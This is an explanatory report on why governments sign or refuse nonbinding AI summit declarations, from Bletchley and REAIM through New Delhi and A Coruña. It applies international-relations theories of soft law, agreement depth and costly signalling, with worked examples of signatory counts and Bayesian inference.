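# Why states join or refuse nonbinding international AI declarations

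## What are these declarations, and which states have joined them?

An international declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which governments state shared aims or promises without creating a legal duty. Most of the prominent ones come from two series of summits. The civilian series began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Its early meetings dealt mainly with the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and later ones paid more attention to access and economic use. The military series, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has met in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (2026). The two subjects are deliberately kept separate. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025),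 the draft of the Paris text sent to EU member states, includes a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI.

Governments have repeatedly refused to sign these declarations even though no court can enforce them, and some have signed one year and refused the next. The United States did not sign in Paris, China did not sign at either Seoul summit, and neither signed in A Coruña.

### Declarations, treaties, resolutions and company pledges

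International lawyers class these declarations as soft law, meaning written international commitments that aim to guide conduct but have no legal force. In this report, a state "endorses" or "signs" a declaration when it agrees to be listed as a supporter.

The word "sign" comes from treaty practice, where it means much more. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. According to its website, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, signing began in Oslo that December, and the convention became binding law only in August 2010. The site lists 111 states parties separately from 12 states that have signed but not ratified. To become a party, a signatory must ratify, often with its parliament's consent, and lodge a formal document with a government or body that acts as depositary. A treaty may also need a minimum number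 of these documents before it takes effect. IALA's *Progress towards Intergovernmental status* gives this threshold as thirty, plus ninety days, for the convention that turns an association concerned with marine navigation aids into an intergovernmental organisation. AI declarations have none of these requirements. Any effect they have begins when the host publishes them.

A UN General Assembly resolution is generally no more binding on states than a summit declaration, but every UN member can vote on it, and each government has to choose between yes, no and abstention. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, have also used this route. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) records the adoption of their joint text in November 2024 by the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. A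 vote also shows dissent more clearly than a summit's list of endorsers. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. A name missing from a summit list can mean refusal, delay or the lack of an invitation. The hosts of the first two REAIM summits, for example, did not invite Russia.

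A state that objects to a summit declaration cannot block it, because the other states can go ahead and leave the objector off the list of those that joined. UN talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, run by consensus, so one objecting state can block a formal decision.

Companies have also made nonbinding pledges, but about their own conduct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. The British technology secretary said they would set risk thresholds above which they would not release a model. A company can carry out that promise itself, whereas the governments at the summit agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, which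 would require further negotiation and then some way to influence the companies.

### How a state joins

The host government organizes most of the process. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian series without a permanent secretariat, in which the host has typically chosen the guests and set the agenda. Sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of state or government who prepare a summit, do most of the negotiating. The Dutch government prepared for the first REAIM meeting by presenting a roadmap at the UN in 2022, then holding regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and an expert workshop, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Ministers met behind closed doors on the summit's second day, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the resulting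 Call to Action at the end.

A declaration's text is usually almost settled before leaders arrive at the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the revised New Delhi text sent to EU delegations on 10 February 2026, which had a blank for the number of countries and "1- A, 2- B, 3- C" in place of the endorsers' names. The published declaration, dated 19 February, differs from it in little more than spelling and grammar. The Indian hosts also dropped the number from the opening sentence, which was sensible because the list kept growing.

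Joining a declaration can take administrative effort even when the text binds nobody. Before the EU could endorse the Paris statement, its member states had to approve it, although the EU calls it a non-binding instrument. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the vote opened on 5 February 2025, was extended twice and closed at 19:09 the next evening with every delegation in favour. Italy attached a statement reserving its decision on a public-interest AI platform mentioned in the text because too few details were available. Some wording changed after the vote. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) replaces the draft's sentence about work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" with a vaguer line taking note of discussions in other forums.

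After the summit, the host posts the list of states that have joined, and other governments can still add themselves. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year late, according to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Older declarations have a more formal process. States can endorse the Safe Schools Declaration, a pledge to protect education in armed conflict, at any time by sending a letter to the Norwegian foreign ministry. The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack's *Safe Schools Declaration Endorsements* describes this process and lists 123 endorsers. The REAIM Call to Action is open even more widely, and ends with an invitation to "all stakeholders worldwide", including companies and universities.

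### What happens if a state breaks its word

A state that breaks one of these declarations faces no legal consequences. Other states cannot take it to court, and the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts set up no procedure for complaints. A government that loses interest does not have to withdraw. The United States declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit, but it was still on the Bletchley list in the version dated 13 February 2025, two days after that summit ended.

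The wording also makes a breach hard to prove. Under the 2026 Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), states and others are to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" and share information "where consistent with national security". The closest the 2023 Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) comes to a firm promise is "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. A state could fail to ensure this and still truthfully say it had worked on it. The host described endorsement as an even weaker commitment, since in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) the listed countries only "underline the need" to put the subject higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help.

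A declaration's aims can lapse without any state breaking them. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers set out to develop proposals on risk thresholds for discussion before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, nine months later, contains no thresholds, and its signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments launched at earlier meetings. The remaining pressure is political, since other governments, journalists and campaigners can remind a state of what it signed. Harjani and Liu treat endorsement as an indicator of how far states support limits on military AI. An earlier RSIS commentary, *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), predicted that the 2024 text would achieve little unless endorsers committed resources to carrying it out.

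### Who has joined

| Summit | Date | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian: Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | At closing, 28 states and the EU; now 29 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian: Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 states and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 states and the EU | Yes (both) | No (neither) |
| Civilian: Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Official list, 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission; a later press count has 61 states and the same two bodies | No | Yes |
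| Civilian: New Delhi | February 2026 (text dated 19 February) | At closing, 86 states and two organisations; latest official list, 90 states and two organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Military: The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | "More than 60" countries at closing; 57 states in a count the next month; no organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Military: Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | 61 states; no organisations | Yes | No |
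| Military: A Coruña | 4–5 February 2026 | At closing, 35 states; latest official list, 45 states; no organisations | No | No |

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count and on whether organisations are included. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) listed 86 countries and two international organisations on the day the New Delhi declaration was released. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the Indian government put the total at 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were added. The list on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since reached 92 names, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. For Paris, the later figure of 61 states comes from Climate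 Action, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories in all.

Sources disagree on the number of endorsements at The Hague. Hoekstra (2023) claimed more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, but Just Security counted 57 a month later, and Harjani and Liu put the number at "more than 50". The lower counts look safer. For A Coruña, Harjani and Liu counted 40 states as of 26 February 2026, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45. The figure for the Seoul REAIM summit comes from the host, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

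The civilian Seoul summit produced two lists, one for leaders and one for ministers, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources sets side by side in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' list is the fairer comparison with Bletchley, because ministers agreed the Bletchley text. On that comparison, the number of states fell by one, from 28 to 27, as Brazil, China and Ireland dropped off and Mexico and New Zealand joined. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead compares 29 signatories at Bletchley with 11 at Seoul and 61 at Paris. The 11 are the leaders' group, which was small by design, so this comparison makes support appear to have collapsed at Seoul.

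With those corrections, the number of states joining the civilian declarations has grown from 28 to 90. Part of that growth comes from inviting more states. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley and all of them signed, whereas the Paris summit drew participants from over 100 countries and its official list has 58 states. Support for the military declarations rose from 57 states to 61, then fell to 45. Lower attendance explains little of the drop. About 80 states took part in The Hague, more than 90 in Seoul and 85 in A Coruña, so the share endorsing fell from roughly seven in ten to two-thirds and then to about half, even counting the late additions in Spain.

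The United States endorsed declarations at five of the seven summits and China at four. Both signed at Bletchley, The Hague and New Delhi, and neither signed in A Coruña. Only the United States signed at the two Seoul summits, and only China signed in Paris. This record suggests that neither country opposes AI declarations as such, and because they made the same choice at four summits, it also doesn't fit the theory that each signs whatever its rival refuses. The New Delhi list is more surprising still, since it includes both Iran and Israel, and both Russia and Ukraine.

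Other states have been far more consistent. Nineteen are on all four civilian lists, counting New Zealand's late entry and the Seoul ministers' statement, including Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Fourteen of the nineteen also endorsed the military text in A Coruña. India has been consistent in a different way, signing a text at each of the four civilian summits (in Seoul the ministers' statement, not the leaders' declaration) but endorsing none of the military texts, although it attended the REAIM summits in The Hague and Seoul.

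## Why do states write agreements that bind nobody?

Businesses usually want contracts that a court will enforce, so that each side can rely on the other, but governments often make agreements without that protection. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, calls this puzzling and lists three ways states could make a promise more credible: putting it in a treaty, agreeing to submit disputes to a tribunal, and setting up monitoring. States routinely leave out all three, as they did in the AI declarations. Most scholars who have studied the puzzle think states make these agreements weak on purpose, but they disagree about the purpose.

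### The rational design framework

The best-known theory of how states shape agreements comes from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They presume that states build institutions to advance their own goals, so differences between institutions are not random. Their definition of an institution covers any explicit, negotiated arrangement that prescribes, forbids or authorises behaviour, which includes a summit declaration as well as the United Nations. They also assume that states are averse to risk, that negotiating takes resources, and that governments expect to deal with one another for long enough to care about future gains.

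The theory compares institutions on five features. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the agreement covers. Centralization is whether a single body does some of the work, such as collecting information or judging disputes. Control is how members make decisions, especially whether one of them has a veto. Flexibility is how the rules accommodate new circumstances, for example through an escape clause or an expiry date. By these measures, the civilian AI summits have little institutional structure, with no secretariat and no veto.

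Koremenos and colleagues explain the five features by four characteristics of the problem that states face. The first is a distribution problem, which arises when several agreements would work but states disagree about which to choose, as when Canada and the United States divide a known catch of salmon. The second is an enforcement problem, which arises when a state could gain by cheating. The third is the number of actors and the inequalities among them. The fourth is uncertainty about what other states are doing, what they want, or the "state of the world", meaning the consequences of anyone's actions. Governments discussing frontier AI face a great deal of uncertainty about the state of the world, because they are making promises about models that nobody has built.

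The paper connects the features to the problems with sixteen conjectures, a term it uses because it argues for each one without deriving it formally. Six of them, on membership and flexibility, bear directly on AI declarations.

Conjecture M1 is that "restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem." When cheating is tempting, a group does better if it can keep the benefits of cooperation from outsiders and cheats. A military alliance can do this by declining to defend non-members. By contrast, membership tends to be open for technical standards, because everyone gains when more countries adopt them and nobody gains by cheating.

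Conjecture M2 is that "restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences." States that doubt one another's motives can set entry conditions that an insincere state would not meet. NATO, for instance, admits a new member only after it has met political conditions and brought its armed forces up to agreed levels. Signing an AI declaration that requires nothing reveals much less about a state's motives.

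M3 predicts the opposite: "Inclusive membership increases with the severity of the distribution problem." When only two states bargain, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. When more states take part, a country that does badly against one partner can make up for it with another, which is one attraction of trade agreements among many countries.

The first conjecture on flexibility, F1, is that "flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world". The paper's example is the Antarctic Treaty. For its first thirty years, the parties met regularly and could change the treaty only by unanimous consent. After that learning period, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

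*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) conjectures that "flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem". The conjecture rests partly on a model in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In that model, states that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because the terms will last longer. A short agreement lowers the stakes of each negotiation. Agreements on commodities such as coffee, for example, typically expire after five to seven years, and the members then bargain again.

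Under F3, "Flexibility decreases with number," because reopening a text is slow when many states must agree to the changes. Commodity agreements among about forty countries therefore come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7 group of rich democracies.

The authors concede that their conjectures can conflict, as they do for AI. There is reason to keep the group small because a rival could gain by cheating on a limit to military or frontier AI, but also reason to make it large because poorer countries want a share of the technology. They suggest using a different feature for each problem, restricting membership to deal with cheating and widening the scope to deal with distribution. The civilian summits have widened their agenda and membership, which fits conjecture M3, although longer guest lists account for part of the growth in membership.

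### What legal force adds

Koremenos and colleagues do not include whether an agreement is legally binding among their five features. They mention it in a short passage on flexibility, saying that people often see soft law as a failure but that it may be a "superior institutional adaptation" to uncertainty. Other work is needed to explain why a government would prefer a declaration to a treaty with the same wording.

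A treaty visibly stakes a country's reputation on keeping its word. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson argues that governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid such a visible pledge, escape the political obstacles of ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, or keep the freedom to change or renounce the deal later. Informal agreements can also settle major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

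Speed clearly matters for AI. States took more than two years to bring the Convention on Cluster Munitions into force after adopting its text, while EU governments cleared the Paris statement in two days. Secrecy is not a reason here, because the host publishes the declaration and the list of signatories, and publicity is much of its purpose. Ambiguity helps negotiators reach agreement but can cause trouble afterwards. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles for relations between their countries. Lipson describes it as vague and, worse, as wrongly suggesting that Washington accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence and of competition in other regions.

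Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree. An agreement can impose a stronger or weaker obligation, use more or less precise terms, and give a third party, such as a court, more or less authority over disputes. Even a treaty can therefore be soft if its terms are loose enough. Abbott and Snidal argue that soft agreements let each state fit a commitment to its own circumstances, and suit problems that governments do not yet understand well enough to predict a binding rule's effects. Frontier AI seems to fit that description well.

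Guzman, who reserves the term soft law for texts that are not treaties, finds this flexibility argument "largely unconvincing". A state would like its own promise to be flexible and the other side's to be firm, but a soft agreement makes both more flexible. States that want an easy exit can write one into a treaty. The added flexibility would be worth having only if the penalties for breaking treaties were so harsh that states kept promises they ought to abandon, and international penalties are much milder than that.

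The alternative explanation in the same paper is that penalties between states are wasteful. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party, but a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation with other governments, and the injured state recovers almost nothing from that loss. Any device that makes a promise more credible therefore also increases the states' combined loss if one of them breaks it.

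Guzman illustrates the point with two states deciding whether to add a dispute clause to an environmental agreement. Each gains 5 if both comply and nothing if both cheat. The clause makes cheating less likely, but a state that loses before the tribunal suffers reputational damage worth 2.

| Agreement | Chance that both comply | Expected gain for each state |
|---|---|---|
| No dispute clause | 50% | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
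| Clause with a small effect | 60% | (0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 2) = 2.2 |
| Clause with a larger effect | 70% | (0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 2) = 2.9 |

With these numbers, the clause is worth including only if it raises the chance of compliance above about 64%. Below that, two sensible governments would leave it out even though it increases compliance. Promises about AI are often vague and hard to check, so a tribunal might do little to improve compliance, in which case the two governments in the example would be better off with a soft text.

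I expect this explanation to work better for partners than for rivals, because a loss of reputation is not a joint loss if Washington gains whenever Beijing loses standing, and vice versa. The reply to the flexibility argument is also weaker for AI than for most subjects. Guzman contends that states have little reason to fear the risk in any single agreement, since they sign so many that good and bad outcomes average out. That will not do much to reassure a government that thinks it could lose its military position through one mistake over AI.

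*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) separates three features that discussions of soft law tend to run together. Legal form is whether the text binds, substance is how deep a change it demands, and structure is what arrangements exist for monitoring and for dealing with breaches. Form is a yes-or-no matter, while the other two vary by degree. Negotiators can trade one feature against another. A government may accept a demanding promise as a pledge when it would refuse the same promise in a treaty, and a government that insists on a treaty may have to settle for weaker contents. The Basel Accord of 1988, for example, set demanding capital standards for banks without binding anyone. The committee behind it has stated that its conclusions were never meant to have legal force.

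The AI declarations have no legal force, which should have left room for more demanding commitments, yet their commitments are modest and they include no real monitoring. Legal form cannot explain this. The number of signatures a host wants is a better explanation.

### Why deep agreements have fewer members

In this literature, an agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom defined it this way in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), a response to scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties although almost nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters much less than patient problem-solving.

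Downs and colleagues accepted the record of compliance but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. In their example, a school board member compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break, so high compliance may only mean that the treaty was easy to follow.

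A model of a tariff agreement shows why treaties that demand more need stronger enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. Each can cheat by raising its tariff again, and the other can respond by suspending the deal for a time. A cut of 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of suspension. As the cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension must last longer. Given how much the model assumes countries value future gains, the largest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37%, and that requires a threat never to cooperate again.

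By this argument, a perfect record of compliance with the Bletchley or Paris texts would prove very little. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* adds that compliance and effectiveness are separate scales. Drivers who do 60 in a 50 zone are breaking the limit, but they may still be driving more slowly than they would without it. Similarly, an ambitious AI declaration that many governments failed to live up to could have more effect than a modest one that all of them honoured. This point offers little support for the existing texts, however, because a promise to "work to ensure" something sets no standard that a government could fail to meet.

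Raustiala notes that states are also less likely to take part in an agreement when their commitments are especially deep, and most likely to when they are shallow. A deep agreement requires more change from some countries than from others. Those with the most to change drop out first, and they may be the ones the agreement most needs. A strict limit on training frontier models would barely affect a country without an AI industry but would heavily constrain the United States and China. A host could collect dozens of signatures for such a text and still fail to restrain anyone building the models.

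Raustiala also expects powerful states to shape agreements to their liking, so that weaker states have to change their behavior more. The AI summits don't fit that expectation very well. The United States and China have both declined to sign more than once, even though the texts required little. Either the hosts did not give them the wording they wanted, or they objected for reasons unrelated to how much the texts required.

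### Objections to the design account

Several critics have argued that the rational design framework leaves out too much. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist invited to comment on the project, questioned its reliance on rational choice without engaging competing explanations or what he saw as deeper ones. John Duffield, in *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (2003), argued that the framework was too narrow. Koremenos and Snidal replied that a research programme has to advance one step at a time. The 2001 paper had already made a similar defence. It set out to test the approach on its own terms, kept the variables few so that very different cases could be compared, and claimed to explain much about institutions "but not everything".

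In a 2016 book, Koremenos tested a series of predictions against a random sample of international agreements submitted to the UN. Governments submit treaties, not summit declarations, so the sample can show how states design binding agreements but provides much less evidence about why they sometimes prefer not to make one.

In *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) objects to the usual account, traced there to rational design, that states create informal bodies when these solve a particular problem better than formal ones would. Roger puts more weight on power and domestic preferences. An informal body may exist because the government of a strong state finds it convenient at home, whether or not it serves the other members equally well. Guzman partly agrees, accepting that domestic politics is surely one reason for soft law. Executives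 can conclude a nonbinding text without waiting for a legislature, which helps an American president who would otherwise need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

Martin (2019) raises the further possibility that states sometimes end up with an informal arrangement by default, because obstacles kept them from the formal one they wanted. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, for example, a single state can block a treaty that most others would accept.

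These accounts all explain why current AI declarations are nonbinding, but they lead to different predictions. If governments write nonbinding texts because they don't yet know what AI will do, the texts should become firmer as evidence accumulates. If the reason is a difficult legislature or a determined objector, better evidence will change little until the politics changes. There have been too few summits to tell, but I think both reasons probably apply.

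### Three predictions for AI declarations

**Vague texts will draw more signatures than specific ones.** A vague promise requires less change and lets each government interpret it in its own way, so fewer governments have a reason to refuse. Because guest lists differ, the prediction should be tested on texts of different precision offered to much the same countries. It fails if the more specific text draws at least as many signatures. It covers only refusals over content, since a government may reject even an empty text because it dislikes the host or the forum.

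**While the technology changes fast, states will prefer soft texts that they can easily replace.** This prediction applies to AI the conjecture that uncertainty leads states to want flexible agreements (F1). The conjecture that agreements become less flexible as more states join (F3) seems to contradict it, since ninety states should find it very hard to revise anything. The summits avoid this problem because each host drafts a new declaration instead of revising the last one, and each government decides again whether to join. This keeps the arrangement flexible, but commitments can disappear between summits, as the Seoul risk thresholds did. A binding AI treaty with precise technical limits and no easy way to amend them would count against the prediction.

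**Where enforcement matters most, the agreements that change what states do will be small.** M1 gives the basic reason, and the tariff model adds that members must be able to notice cheating and punish it. Only a few countries can build frontier models, so a limit on those models would need only those countries to take part, along with some means of verification. Even an agreement between just the United States and China could fail, because security rivalry could lead either to fear that restraint would favour the other. The clearest evidence against the prediction that effective agreements will be small would be an agreement among a hundred states that measurably held back the leading developers.

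## What does a signature tell other states if it costs nothing?

A declaration that requires little can collect ninety signatures, but a signature reveals little about a government if almost any government would sign. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that an insincere state would lose too much by imitating. A promise to use military AI responsibly is cheap talk, while opening a data centre to foreign inspectors would be a costly signal because a government with something to hide has much more to lose from the visit.

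### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, which means incurring them upfront, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, which may cost nothing at the start but exposes them to punishment, usually by their own voters, if they don't follow through. Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for a way to make American threats to fight for distant interests believable.

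In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a signal convinces a rival only if its cost is high enough to deter bluffers. If a smaller cost were enough, insincere leaders would accept it too, and the rival would stop believing the signal.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international agreements, which may work as commitments or as costly signals. Signing an AI declaration involves almost no sunk cost. Whether it constrains a government later depends on whether voters or other governments would punish a broken promise.

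### When free statements still inform

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that people can sometimes reasonably believe a statement that costs nothing, but that talking does not generally lead them to an efficient outcome. Much depends on whether the speaker and the listener want similar things. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarises the standard model, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

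Suppose one government knows how dangerous a new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A second government will choose how strict to make its rules on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the danger. The first government wants the rules to be 0.1 stricter than the danger level. It cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the second would expect it to exaggerate. It can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The second government responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the first government wants rules of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the words. Below 0.3 it does better with "low", and above 0.3 with "high". If it wanted rules 0.25 stricter than the second government did, no costless statement it made would be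 informative.

States can probably learn something from declarations about dangers they share, such as an accident that would hurt everyone. They learn much less about whether other states will show restraint. Every government wants its rivals to believe that it will hold back, whether or not it will, so the claim does not show which governments are honest.

A nonbinding text can also help when states mainly want to match one another. Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) models two firms considering a market with room for only one. Each wants to be the one that enters, but both lose if both enter. Talking beforehand helped them coordinate, though never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell noted that the analysis also fits the choice of compatibility standards. Governments choosing a common vocabulary for AI testing are in a similar position. Each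 may prefer its own terms, but once dozens of governments have published the same ones, a government gains little by using others.

### What an observer should conclude from a signature

A simple calculation shows how little a free pledge reveals. Suppose half of all states are sincere, meaning that they intend to keep the pledge, and an observer cannot tell which. Sincere states sign with probability 0.9 and insincere ones with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, divides the chance that a state is sincere and signs by the chance that any state signs:

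(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The signature raises the observer's belief that the state is sincere from 0.50 to 0.53. If signing brought inspections, so that insincere states signed with probability only 0.2, the same calculation would raise that belief to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82.

A refusal is also evidence of whether a state is sincere. When signing costs nothing, one in ten sincere states and two in ten insincere states refuse, so the probability that a refusing state is sincere falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33. With inspections, it falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 0.11.

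| Pledge | Sincere states that sign | Insincere states that sign | Belief after a signature | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| With inspections | 90% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Free, but sincere states are more cautious | 70% | 80% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

When a state gives up nothing by signing, a refusal shifts an observer's belief by 17 points and a signature by only 3, because nearly every state signs. This is a good reason for journalists to report which states did not sign.

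However, the direction of the change depends on why states refuse. In the last row of the table, sincere states refuse more often than insincere ones, perhaps because a government that means to keep its word reads the text more carefully. A refusal is then evidence that a state is sincere. An observer who doesn't know which row applies can learn very little from whether a state signs or refuses.

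The inspection row also rests on a generous assumption, that inspections deter no sincere states. Some would worry that the inspectors were spies. If only half of the sincere states signed, the belief that a signer is sincere would still be 0.71, but the belief that a refuser is sincere would be 0.38, slightly higher than for a refuser of the free pledge.

### Why a government might refuse a free pledge

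States often stay out of treaties they sincerely support. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) studies why governments ratify human rights treaties and what happens when they do. It uses the term "false negatives" for governments that may support a treaty in principle but fail to ratify it. The United States, for example, has not ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, although its own laws protect women fairly well. Simmons attributes such failures to domestic hurdles. A legislature may have to approve the treaty by a large majority, a country's states or provinces may resist losing powers, and courts may later apply the treaty in ways the government cannot predict.

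These hurdles explain little about AI declarations, which need no ratification. A government that refuses one must have other reasons.

A government that refuses to sign a declaration most of its peers have signed attracts attention and can expect their criticism, which makes the refusal more convincing to other audiences. AI companies may doubt a minister who merely says that regulation will be light, but they have more reason to believe one who accepts embarrassment abroad to make the point. The refusal is also more convincing to voters who dislike international bodies, or to an ally that wants company in staying out. The American refusal in Paris could have helped convince several of these audiences at once.

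A government may also refuse to sign because it expects even a nonbinding declaration to have consequences later. Opponents at home can quote it, and the next summit's host can use it as the starting point for a firmer commitment. This concern matters most to governments that care about keeping their word or whose critics can make trouble for them.

### Why insincere governments sign

Simmons calls insincere signers "strategic ratifiers". They join because others are joining and they want to avoid criticism, or because they hope for quick diplomatic or domestic rewards. Any consequences of failing to comply come later, if at all. Burundi, Cambodia and Uzbekistan had all ratified the six core human rights treaties covered in the book, but Simmons considers none of them a model of respect for human dignity. States copied their neighbours most often in regions where information about actual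 conduct was scarce and a false promise was less likely to be discovered.

The rewards for signing may be smaller than governments hope. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, describes follow-up work with Richard Nielsen on whether states benefited from ratifying treaties on civil rights and torture. They found virtually no sign of extra aid, trade or investment, and little praise. The US State Department never mentioned a ratification in 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008. An AI summit offers more immediate publicity, with leaders on stage and a published list of signatories, so the attraction of signing is probably greater, even if it fades quickly.

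Simmons doubts that ratifying human rights treaties places no burden on governments, because if it didn't, they would have ratified at once. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights took ten years to gather the 35 ratifications it needed to take effect. The New Delhi AI declaration had 86 states when the summit closed. By Simmons's test, joining an AI declaration comes much closer to placing no burden on governments, so these declarations should attract a larger share of insincere signers.

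### Do signatories behave differently, and is the signature the reason?

If states that sign an agreement behave better than states that do not, the agreement may have changed their conduct (influence), or it may have attracted states that were going to behave well anyway (selection). In either case, the signature helps a rival decide whether to trust the signatory, but a host who hopes to change behaviour needs influence.

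The best-known dispute over this question concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, in which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studied up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. They were already behaving like signatories in those years, partly because the Fund's staff generally urged members to sign only after removing most restrictions.

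Von Stein then used a statistical model that allows hidden motives, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, to affect both signing and later conduct. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the treaty's apparent effect in a standard model. In the first year after a state lifted its restrictions, signing still made it 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back, but the effect almost vanished after that. This suggests the treaty worked mainly as a screening device, because joining took enough effort to keep out states that would not comply.

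Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to cheat in a crisis, but it will try harder not to if it has staked its reputation on complying. They also argued that von Stein's model cannot give reliable estimates, because one of its variables marks the years after a state has signed and so predicts signing almost perfectly. They attributed most of the gap between von Stein's result and Simmons's earlier, larger one to other modelling choices.

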